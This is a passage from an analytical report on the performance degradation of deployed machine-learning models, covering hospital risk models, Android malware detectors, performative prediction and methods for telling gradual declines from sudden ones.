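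The study measures calibration partly by its slope, which shows whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 is ideal. If it is below 1, high predictions are too high and low ones too low. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of about 83%, and those predicted at 1% have a true risk of nearly 4%.

| System | AUROC: validation | First 6 months | Later | Slope: validation | First 6 months | Later |
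|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

All four systems also came to overstate risk on average. System A's later calibration intercept was −0.36, which by the usual definition means the true odds were about 30% lower than predicted. Some of the overstatement could be because staff acted on the alerts and prevented the events.

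The validation figures come from data collected before deployment, so the first drop in the table may not be degradation. The average slope was 0.08 lower in the first three months than in validation, and part of that gap may reflect the move from a prepared dataset to live data. Comparing the later period with the first six months avoids this problem. In that comparison, AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.04 and the slope by 0.06 to 0.17, so the systems got worse in use, but by less than they appear to when compared with validation.

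In Systems A and B, the calibration slope fell clearly within six months, while AUROC changed by only 0.01, well within the margin of error. In System D, an imaging system, however, AUROC dropped by 0.03 in the first six months, when the confidence interval for the slope still included 1, so ranking declined at least as early as calibration.

The two measures also overlap, so part of what looks like an early warning from calibration is the same loss of ranking measured on a more sensitive scale. When sick and healthy patients become harder to tell apart but the predictions stay just as spread out, the predictions become too extreme and the slope falls. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal and constant width, a fall in AUROC from 0.82 to 0.78 corresponds to a 16% smaller distance between the groups' average scores, which by itself would lower the slope from 1 to 0.84. System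 A's slope fell further, to 0.71, so it had some additional calibration problem. For System D, the loss of ranking would predict a slope of about 0.75, lower than the 0.89 observed.

### Changes in workflow and changes in patients

*Validation is not enough* also found that, alongside the decline, more of the expected inputs were missing when the models ran, especially recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. In Systems A and B, the standardised association between missing inputs and the calibration slope was about −0.4. For changes in patient demographics, it was about −0.05 and not distinguishable from zero in any of the four systems. Workflow indicators explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in slope, compared with 5% to 7% for patient-population indicators, depending on which system was left out.

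These are associations between trends. If missing data and miscalibration both increase over two years, they will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. Each system also supplied only 18 to 24 months of data, which is a short time for a hospital's patients to change much. The EuroSCORE series covered a decade, during which both the patients and the quality of their care changed a great deal. Workflow may matter most in the first years and medical progress later.

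The results are also limited because the four systems are anonymous and come from a single organisation, so outsiders cannot check whether they are typical. The study states that its effect sizes should not be treated as universal. It also excluded systems whose owners had retrained them or changed their thresholds. Even so, it used the inputs as they stood when each model ran, so it could capture the effects of late and missing data, which the German study could not. If such data are a major cause of degradation, tests on archived records will tend to make models look too stable.

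Experience at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, supports the emphasis on workflow. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms used there to process medical images. One stopped running because someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. A change in technical architecture cut off another. A third, which outlines arteries supplying the brain, often failed on the large, thinly sliced images from new CT scanners. When it failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44.

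These failures produced no output, which makes them easier to notice than a wrong prediction. Cook and colleagues do not report whether the algorithms became less accurate when they ran, and the team began systematic monitoring only in 2024. Their account is therefore good evidence that hospital systems break, but it provides little evidence about gradual degradation in imaging.

### One model, several verdicts

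The sepsis model at hospital M shows how much a conclusion can depend on the measure. Doctors often judge an alert system by its net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. With N patients and an alert threshold of t,

net benefit = (correct alerts / N) − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t).

This model's threshold was a predicted risk of 2.67%, so the penalty factor is 0.027 and one correct alert offsets about 36 false ones. For simplicity, suppose every patient with sepsis triggered an alert in both years.

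| For 10,000 patients at hospital M | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 167 | 166 |
| Patients with an alert | 1,186 | 1,717 |
| False alerts | 1,019 | 1,551 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14% | 10% |
| Net benefit, in correct alerts | 139 | 123 |
| AUROC × 100 | 96.3 | 95.6 |

False alerts rose by half, but net benefit fell by only 11% because each false alert carries so little weight in that measure. A nurse responding to the alerts would say the model had become much worse, even though its AUROC barely changed. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the extra alerts came from longer patient records, which contain more observations that can trigger an alert. But records also grew at hospital H, where alerts did not increase.

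To compare clinical benefit, they adjusted the data so that each condition was equally common in every year. This is a sensible way to isolate changes in the model's ability, but it is another choice that favours stability, because it removes any harm caused by a change in the event rate.

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a US model that ranks more than five million veterans by their risk of hospital admission or death in the next 90 days. They applied the original formula to records from 2016 to 2020. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who died or went into hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. AUROC remained stable, but the predicted risks became unreliable for the patients with the highest scores.

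Over the same period, the share of all veterans with one of these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mostly around the start of the pandemic. The model identified about 48% of these veterans in both the first and last years. Because it always flags the tenth of veterans it ranks highest, identifying 48% at the lower event rate gives a precision of 14.4%, almost exactly what Kolla and colleagues observed. A new model that ranked veterans equally well would have had the same drop in precision. From 2016 to 2018, before the event rate fell, Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline on any of their six main measures.

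AUROC alone therefore shows little degradation in EuroSCORE, the kidney-injury models, the German hospitals or the veterans' model, but calibration or false alarms show it in all of them. The right measure depends on how the model is used. A hospital that fills 20 places in a care programme with its highest-risk patients needs a good ranking, and miscalibration does it no harm. Calibration matters when a surgeon tells a patient the chance of dying, because that number has to be accurate.

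Rankings often stay stable in these records, but not always. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed models predicting death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery from 2014 to 2023, and accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all three. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) describe four models that predicted hospital deaths from 1.83 million Maryland records and stayed useful for more than a year before gradually declining. They also describe five machine-learning models of risk in British heart surgery that showed strong evidence of degradation between 2012 and 2019.

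### A registry and a trial

A national registry of deployed models could settle how common degradation is in hospitals by supplying the saved inputs and true outcomes needed for the random survey described earlier. Heart surgery registries show that hospitals can collect outcomes on this scale. The Dutch registry covers all 16 of the country's heart surgery centres and audits their data, although more than a third of the patients in the EuroSCORE II study still lacked at least one value.

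Monitoring of machine-learning systems is less developed in medical imaging. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) says that radiology departments often rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. Automation could make outcomes even harder to obtain, because if software reports a chest X-ray as normal and no radiologist looks at it, nobody will know whether the report was right. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests having radiologists read a random sample of those X-rays.

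Each model should first run on live data for a few months without staff seeing its predictions. This baseline would separate the initial gap between prepared and live data from any later decline. To measure a change in the ratio of actual to predicted events to within 10%, the registry would also need about 770 events in each period. Hospital M would take two years or more to see that many cases of delirium, so hospitals would have to pool their results for rare conditions.

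A registry could not show whether degradation harms patients, because doctors may ignore bad predictions or compensate for them. A trial could randomly assign hospitals either to keep the same model or to receive a newly trained one every year, then compare deaths, complications and false alarms over several years. Alerts also change the outcomes used to judge them, and a randomised trial would help with this problem because it would compare how patients fared rather than how well each model predicted their outcomes.

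## Fields where people adapt to the model

The hospital models became less accurate mostly because patients, medical care and record-keeping changed for reasons unrelated to the models. Data can also change because people respond to a model. For example, a malware author may disguise a program until detectors miss it, or a doctor may treat a patient whom a model has flagged. A fixed model might degrade faster under these conditions. Malware detection has the longest record on this question.

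### How random splits flattered malware detectors

An Android malware detector classifies an app from features such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Many malicious apps belong to families, which are groups of close variants of the same code. Researchers used to test detectors mainly by shuffling apps from several years, training on nine-tenths of them and testing on the rest. Apps from a family that first appeared in 2016 would then be in both the training and test sets, so the detector could recognise variants of apps it had trained on. A detector deployed at the end of 2014 would have been trained before that family appeared.

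Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of malware caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Two published Android malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, scored 0.91 and 0.83 when apps were split randomly into training and test sets. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

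Some of that drop reflects the random split's larger training set rather than degradation. Pendlebury and colleagues also trained on later apps and tested on earlier ones, which gave scores of 0.76 for Drebin and 0.49 for MaMaDroid. The test malware predated the training apps, so it could not have been a response to them, yet about half of Drebin's drop and two-thirds of MaMaDroid's still appeared.

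They proposed three rules for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app. The malicious and harmless apps in each test window must come from the same period, or the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones instead. The share of malware in the test must match the share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android. When they broke only this last rule and used 90% malware in both training and testing, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96, about the same as the 0.95 that a program would have scored by calling every app malicious.

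To summarise a detector's performance over N test periods, they introduced the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in period k, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum of [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

AUT measures how well a detector did over the whole period, not how fast it declined. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7, the same as three monthly scores of 0.7. Over 24 months, AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used Drebin's features.

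An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), tested Drebin and the neural network, both trained on apps from 2014, over the following four years. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. The neural network did better than Drebin in the second year, but their AUTs over all four years were nearly equal, at 0.49 for the neural network and 0.50 for Drebin.

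### Detectors tested through 2025

Newer datasets extend the record. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained four types of detector on the first two years. These are the average results for LightGBM, a gradient-boosting method that had the highest F1 at the start:

| | Held-out apps, 2013–14 | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
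| F1 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| Harmless apps flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| AUROC | 0.996 | 0.741 | 0.780 |

The share of malware missed is the most useful of these figures because it doesn't depend on how common malware is in the test data, which varies from year to year. In the last period, the detector missed more malware even though its AUROC was slightly higher. Some of the extra misses must therefore have come from malware scores falling below the alarm threshold, not from worse ranking. An operator could have caught more malware by lowering the threshold, but would also have had more false alarms.

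In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors only on apps from 2013. LightGBM's F1 was 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.36 on later ones. F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.71 even for a method that learned from 400 newly labelled apps every month. The two studies share several researchers and drew their apps from the same archive, AndroZoo, so *McNdroid* is not independent confirmation.

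*Moirae* (2026) reports a similar decline in a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, whose accuracy fell from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021. The accuracy of a system of AI agents with no training on the task stayed between about 87% and 92%. However, the agents may have had an advantage if the general-purpose models behind them learned from text written after 2021, because this would break the rule that training data must be older than test data.

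The measured decline also depends heavily on how researchers build the dataset. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two datasets that cover 2014 to 2018 and follow all three rules. In the year after training, Drebin's AUT was between 0.85 and 0.91 on the first dataset and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the second, depending on the training year. Apps counted as malware in the first dataset only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged them, compared with four in the second. The higher threshold may have left the first dataset with easier cases.

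It also took most of its malware from one collection and its harmless apps from Google Play. Chow and colleagues tested such a mismatch separately. The Drebin detector had mostly learned where apps came from, so its score fell from 0.90 when malicious and harmless apps came from different sources to 0.08 when they swapped the sources in the test.

Changes in the share of malware can add to an apparent decline. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) found that accuracy fell as the gap between training and testing grew, but harmless apps made up 85% of the test set in one half of the period and 33% in the other.

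The tests may also overstate the decline that users see. Companies told Chow and colleagues that old malware still circulates years after it first appeared. Pendlebury and colleagues dated each app by when its code last changed, so a 2014 app still infecting phones in 2016 would not count as a 2016 case, though an old detector would probably recognise it.

### How much of the decline opponents cause

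Researchers trained these detectors on archived apps, often years after the apps appeared, so malware authors were not responding to these particular detectors. They may, however, have been trying to evade commercial products that use similar features. The results show how malware changed overall, and only part of that change may have been an attempt to escape detection.

Android itself has also changed. Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps moved further from their 2013 distribution than those of malware did, especially features describing how an app's functions call one another. Developers of harmless apps have no reason to hide from a detector, so new Android versions and programming practices are a more likely cause. Kamol and colleagues also fixed their list of permissions and other static features using apps from 2013, so the detector's input could not include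 permissions introduced later.

This seems to conflict with Haque and colleagues' suggestion that false alarms stayed low because harmless apps were more consistent, but a harmless app can change a great deal without starting to resemble known malware. Malware that no longer resembles the old kind is likely to pass as harmless, so the rise in missed malware could come from deliberate disguise or from malware developers adopting the same new tools as everyone else.

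Detectors for Windows programs and PDF files also face opponents, but they seem to decline more slowly. The extended version of *TESSERACT* gives an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months for Windows and 0.97 over ten weeks for PDFs, compared with 0.61 over 24 months for Drebin on Android. The paper suggests that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android.

The comparison is rough. The Windows test counted a program as malware only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, and ten weeks is a short time for a detector to degrade. The largest drop on Windows, in early 2018, also came when the dataset's creators had added malware that was harder to detect. Even so, the results give some reason to doubt that the presence of opponents alone determines how fast a detector degrades.

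### When a model changes its own data

People can also change a model's data without trying to defeat the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when acting on them changes the data. For example, a bank charges a borrower more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

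The theory also covers people who game a model. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of credit scoring, applicants change details such as their number of open credit lines, but this doesn't affect whether they will repay. The same inputs then correspond to a different risk of default than before, so the model has caused concept drift.

In standard learning theory, the data come from one fixed distribution. Here, a model with parameters θ produces its own distribution, D(θ). Retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss (the measure of error that training minimises) on the data that the previous model produced:

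θ_new = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_old).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data distribution can move in response to a one-unit change in the model's parameters, measured by the average distance data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The curvature γ is the minimum rate at which the slope of the loss increases as the parameters move, so a high γ means the data determine the best parameters firmly. The smoothness β is the most that the slope can change when either the parameters or a data point moves by one unit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 when the condition holds.

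Suppose a bank's model has one parameter, θ, which is the predicted default rate for a group of similar borrowers. The loss is (y − θ)², where y is 1 for a borrower who defaults and 0 for one who repays. The slope of this loss is 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2 and the condition becomes ε < 1. If the bank charged its lowest interest rate, 6% of the group would default. The bank raises the interest rate for each percentage point of predicted risk, and each increase adds 0.4 percentage points to the true default rate. The true default rate is therefore 6% + 0.4θ, and ε is 0.4.

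| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Retrained once | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| Retrained twice | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Retrained three times | 9.7% | 9.9% |

Each retraining moves the predictions 60% of the remaining distance toward 6%/(1 − 0.4) = 10%. If every predicted point added 1.2 points to the true rate, the error would grow with each retraining, and the predictions would keep rising until something else limited them.

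The model's prediction of a 10% default rate is well calibrated, but 4 of every 10 defaults happen because of the interest rates it led the bank to charge, so a stable model can be accurate and still do harm.

The theory assumes that deploying a given model always produces the same data. If the bank never retrained its original model, the default rate would rise to 8.4% and stay there. The model would lose accuracy only once, as borrowers responded. A model keeps degrading only if something else happens, such as the response spreading slowly or opponents continuing to learn.

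The proof also requires the loss to have a minimum curvature, which the losses of large neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey with the same main title, describes similar results for cases where several models retrain at the same time and where people lose trust in a model after inaccurate predictions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends the study of stability to language models, but notes that the standard results still require the response to be weak relative to the curvature of the loss.

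### When a warning prevents the event

In the bank's case, the prediction helps to bring about the default. A medical prediction can instead prompt treatment that prevents the predicted event. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 30% risk of a complication for 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients and a 5% risk for the others. Doctors then treat all 1,000 high-risk patients, and the treatment prevents nine in ten of their complications.

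| | Before doctors use the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 1,000 flagged patients | 300 | 30 |
| Complications among the other 9,000 | 450 | 450 |
| Predicted risk of flagged patients | 30% | 30% |
| Observed risk of flagged patients | 30% | 3% |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The model has prevented 270 complications, and its estimates of what would happen without treatment are still correct. But by the usual measures it has degraded badly, because its predictions for flagged patients are ten times too high and it ranks patients slightly worse than chance.

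Retraining could then harm patients. If the new model isn't given data on who received the treatment, it will assign patients like the flagged ones a risk of only 3%, lower than everyone else's. Doctors who trust it will stop treating them, and the 300 complications will return. After the next retraining, the model will flag such patients again.

Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example of such a cycle. An event never happens if its predicted probability is at least one-half, and always happens otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0. The outcome jumps when the prediction crosses the threshold, so no finite ε bounds the response and the condition for stability fails. A hospital that treats everyone above a fixed predicted risk creates a similar jump, though a smaller one if the treatment often fails or doctors ignore some alerts. Recording who received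 treatment helps only if some similar patients went without it, because otherwise the hospital cannot estimate the risk without treatment from its data.

In *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (2021), Reynard, Martin and colleagues expected that using T-MACS, a formula that hospitals in Greater Manchester use to assess patients with chest pain, would degrade its performance. They planned to follow about 14,000 visits from 2016 to 2020. But all the patients were to come from hospitals already using T-MACS, so the study could not separate the effect of using it from other changes in patients or tests. T-MACS may also be less affected than the model in the example because it mainly identifies heart attacks that have already begun, and treatment cannot remove that diagnosis.

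### Opponents and feedback in ordinary software

Attackers also adapt to software that doesn't use machine learning. Malware writers disguise their code so that antivirus programs that search for fixed patterns miss it. A web server whose code stays the same still becomes less safe as attackers discover its flaws.

Programmers can often remove a flaw once they know about it, and they can build some programs to withstand opponents who know exactly how the programs work. Cryptographers, for example, design encryption so that only the key has to stay secret. A malware detector lacks this protection if it relies on features that tend to accompany malware, because attackers can change those features and keep the harmful function.

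Conventional programs have less trouble when ordinary users change their behavior in response to them, because the change doesn't usually make the program's answers wrong. If workers turn down overtime after seeing their tax bill, the payroll program will still calculate the correct tax on their new income, because the law defines the right answer. But a model that had learned to predict who would work overtime would start making mistakes.

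### How to isolate the effect of adaptation

The existing figures fit the idea that opponents speed up degradation, but they don't establish it. The AUROC of Haque and colleagues' LightGBM detector fell by about 0.25 within four years, whereas most of the hospital models lost less than 0.05 over two to ten years. But the classifier of Stack Exchange questions lost more than 0.3 in one year, although nobody had an obvious reason to evade it. These fields also differ in how quickly their technology changes and how researchers label the data.

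A fairer comparison would use two tasks on the same apps. Researchers could train one model to detect malware and another to distinguish games from shopping apps, using the same features and training period. New Android versions would affect both models, but only malware authors would have a reason to evade detection. If the two tasks were about equally hard initially, a faster decline in the malware detector would suggest that malware authors were adapting.

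An experiment could test more directly whether malware authors adapt to the detectors in use. A security company could train many pairs of equally accurate detectors that rely on different features. It would randomly choose one detector from each pair to block apps and run the other on the same apps without blocking anything. If the blocking detectors lost accuracy faster, malware authors would probably be responding to them. The difference would be a minimum estimate of this effect, because a disguise that gets past one detector may also get past its partner.

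In medicine, researchers could randomly assign hospitals either to show doctors a model's predictions or to record the predictions without showing them. Any degradation in the second group would come from outside changes alone, and the difference between the groups would measure the effect of using the model. The trial would have to begin before doctors knew whether the model helped, because once they knew it did, withholding its warnings would be hard to justify.

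## Whether the decline is gradual, stepwise or sudden

Measurements a year or more apart, like many of those for malware detectors, can show how far a model fell without showing how it got there. The decline could take at least four shapes. In a steady loss, performance drops by a similar amount each month. In a stepwise loss, it stays level for long periods between drops. A collapse is a single large drop. In a seasonal loss, performance falls at the same time each year and then recovers. Here is how each might look for an invented model, with accuracy in per cent:

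| Shape | At deployment | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady loss | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Stepwise loss | 90 | 83 | 83 | 75 | 75 |
| Collapse | 90 | 90 | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| Seasonal loss | 90 | 75 | 90 | 75 | 90 |

Tests run only at deployment and again after 18 months would show the same 15-point fall in every row. The pattern of decline matters to an operator because a steady loss gives some warning of what comes next, a collapse gives none, and a seasonal loss ends without repair.

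### How averages hide sudden failures

Suppose a company deploys many models. Each is 90% accurate until some random moment, when its accuracy drops to 70% and stays there. Working models break down at a constant rate, called the hazard, of 5% a month. After t months, the share of broken models is 1 − e^(−0.05t) and the average accuracy is 70 + 20e^(−0.05t) percent.

| Months since deployment | 0 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
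|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of models that have broken | 0% | 26% | 45% | 70% | 83% |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 85% | 81% | 76% | 73% |
| Median accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |

After a year, 45% of the models have broken and average accuracy is 81%, although no model scores 81%. A chart of the average would show a smooth decline, but it would look the same if every model had slowly lost accuracy along that curve. A pooled curve therefore cannot show that individual models decline gradually, however many models it includes.

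With random breaks, the standard deviation of the individual models' scores after a year is 10 points, but it would be zero if all the models declined together. Vela and colleagues found a widening gap between the best and worst models in some of their experiments. Random breaks would produce such a gap, but so would steady declines at different speeds, so researchers need to follow each model separately.

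Averaging across many hospitals that use the same model can also hide steps. EuroSCORE's overestimate of deaths grew over a decade of heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland. The combined figures could have changed smoothly even if each hospital's death rate had dropped suddenly when it adopted a better technique, provided hospitals did so in different years.

### When the data and the performance change differently

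Fernández-Narro and colleagues classify the start of a pandemic or a move to new record-keeping software as an abrupt shift, an ageing population as a gradual one, and the flu season as a recurring one. They expect a model's performance to change in the same pattern as the data, which is a reasonable first guess but often wrong.

One reason is that many models decide by comparing a score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a model inspects factory parts with a camera and accepts those that score above zero. Good parts score 10 on average at first, but as the lamp dims, the average falls by one point a month. The table shows the share of good parts the model accepts, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

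| Months since deployment | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts are nearly alike (standard deviation 1) | 100% | 100% | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| Parts vary more (standard deviation 5) | 98% | 79% | 66% | 50% | 34% |

The lamp dims at the same steady rate in both rows. When the parts are nearly alike, there are hardly any errors for a long period, and then almost all the parts cross the threshold within a few months. When the parts vary more, they cross at different times, so the loss is gradual.

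An abrupt event can also change the data slowly. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, describe a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation. Clalit used a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients would need hospital care in the next year, so that nurses could contact them first. One input was the patient's most recent result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged tissue. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new LDH testing kit. Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the LDH values by mid-2023, and their distribution kept moving away from the old one for 18 months.

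The change was slow because a patient's old result stayed in use until the next test. The formula for the breaking models also applies to patients. If patients had new tests at a constant rate of 5% a month, 14% would have a result from the new kit after three months and 59% after 18 months. The distribution therefore changes gradually, even though each patient's value changes in one step.

Noori and colleagues estimated the effect by running the model on past data with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the predicted risk differed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than one point for about 1%. These changes in predictions are small for a model used to decide whom a nurse should call first. The simulation did not measure whether the model became less accurate.

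Some shifts are harmless, and *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason it is hard to know when to retrain. Fernández-Narro and colleagues found an example in 2.57 million emergency calls recorded in the Valencia region of Spain from 2014 to 2025. They trained models to predict from the dispatcher's notes whether a patient's life was in immediate danger. The notes changed abruptly at the end of 2014, when the service introduced new protocols and a new system for storing information. After that they drifted continuously, with a seasonal cycle and another visible change in March 2020. Models trained only on the earliest notes did worst on later calls, as expected. But AUROC peaked in 2020, whichever years the models were trained on. The researchers think lockdown reduced the variety of emergencies and made the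 remaining ones easier to classify.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

The best-documented sudden change in a deployed model's output involves the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system from the hospital-software company Epic Systems. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 and aligned the hospitals' records by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

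| Weeks from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share had stayed at 9% or 10% for the previous eight weeks, then more than doubled within a month and levelled off. This would look like a single step on a yearly chart but is a steep slope on a weekly one, so the apparent shape depends on how often someone measures. The slope is also an average across hospitals. The share rose at most of the larger ones, while the smaller ones varied, and some hospitals may have changed faster than the average suggests.

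The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and attribute them to changes in the patients. They add that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. One of them chaired the committee that decided to switch off the alerts.

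Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients. If none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9% to 14%. But the number of alerts also rose by 410 a day, so patients in hospital must have become sicker or the model must have flagged more of them by mistake. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. The case is strong evidence that a model's alerts can become unmanageable within weeks, but it doesn't show that the model became worse at ranking patients by risk.

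Cabanillas Silva and colleagues saw no surge in alerts at their two German hospitals during the pandemic, but they compared whole years, so they could have missed a short surge. If alerts had doubled for five weeks and then returned to normal, the annual rate would have risen by only about 10%.

### Other dated changes

Shopping data changed just as quickly. The American grocery-delivery company Instacart uses a model to predict whether a shop has an item in stock. According to Fortune (2020), the model became increasingly inaccurate from mid-March 2020, and a measure of how many items shoppers found dropped from 93% to 61%, which prompted engineers to retrain the model. Instacart attributes the problem to rapid changes in stock, which its model at the time had difficulty tracking. Fortune published the figures in early June, so the drop took at most 12 weeks. But empty shelves reduce the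 number of items found even when the predictions are right, so the 32-point drop may overstate the model's decline.

The veterans' risk model described earlier also declined in a step. In the yearly figures of Kolla and colleagues, its precision, the share of flagged veterans who died or went into hospital, was 18%, 19%, 18%, 16% and 14% for predictions made in 2016 through 2020. Precision was roughly level for the first three years and then fell. Most of the large changes in the model's inputs, such as the number of office visits and the use of telehealth, also came at the end. Yet when the researchers removed those inputs and retrained the model on the 2016 data, precision fell just as much. This fits the earlier finding that the lower event rate accounts for nearly all of the drop.

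The pandemic may not fully explain that lower rate. The event rate first fell for predictions made in December 2019, which Kolla and colleagues checked against the following 90 days. Even if all admissions had stopped in mid-March, this would have removed only about a sixth of the period, but the rate fell by a fifth.

Software changes can cause a stepwise decline in a model's performance even when the patients haven't changed. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) cite a study of intensive-care records in which AUROC for predicting death dropped suddenly when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. Finlayson and colleagues list similar causes, including new laboratory tests, new diagnosis codes and routine software updates that redefine an input without notice. Most of these changes happen on an exact date, even if nobody tells the people who run the model.

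Some sudden changes are temporary. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a study of deaths around surgery, found that the patient data changed abruptly at the start of the pandemic and had almost returned to normal after the second wave. Noori and colleagues found much shorter disruptions in New York, where the Mount Sinai hospitals use a model to predict which patients will miss an appointment. During storms, floods and heat waves, the model's AUROC dropped by as much as 0.084 from a baseline of 0.646. Such a model may not need retraining, because the weather will improve before the retraining is finished.

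Few studies publish a separate curve for each frozen model. *Prepared for the Unknown*, the study of computing workloads described earlier, publishes one for each of its 16 series. Besides the temporary jumps, errors in forecasting memory use rose gradually on five of the eight machines. On another machine, errors for memory and processor use rose in the same few weeks, which suggests a common cause. The researchers judged these shapes by eye, so some of the gradual rises could be a series of small steps.

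### Tests that can distinguish the shapes

A trend test checks whether later scores tend to be lower than earlier ones. A change-point test splits the record at each possible date and checks whether two separate levels fit much better than one. Neither test is enough to identify the shape of the decline, because a single step also produces a downward trend, and a steady decline also has a date that splits it best.

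A better method is to fit both a line and a step to the same record and compare the fits. They can be hard to tell apart, because the best straight line reproduces 75% of the variation from a single drop halfway through the record, and the best single step reproduces 75% of the variation from a steady decline. Only the remaining quarter helps distinguish the two shapes, so identifying the shape takes roughly four times as many cases as detecting that performance has fallen.

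Many hospitals do not have that much data. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a model that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. It ran in the background at Amsterdam's university hospitals for a year, covering 3,035 visits. Monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, a spread of 0.18, but there were only about 34 positive cultures a month. With so few, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.16 over twelve months even if the model were perfectly stable.

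Schinkel and colleagues used control charts, which mark the range a measure normally stays within. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that points outside this range suggest a specific cause that staff should investigate. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside its range, but the model's performance never did. This rules out a collapse in performance, but not a modest decline. With Amsterdam's patient numbers, reliably detecting a lasting drop of 0.05 in AUROC would take about two and a half years of data. Showing that the drop happened in one step would take about ten years, even if the researchers knew which date to test. Pooling hospitals would provide more cases but would also bring back the averaging problem, unless all the hospitals changed at once.

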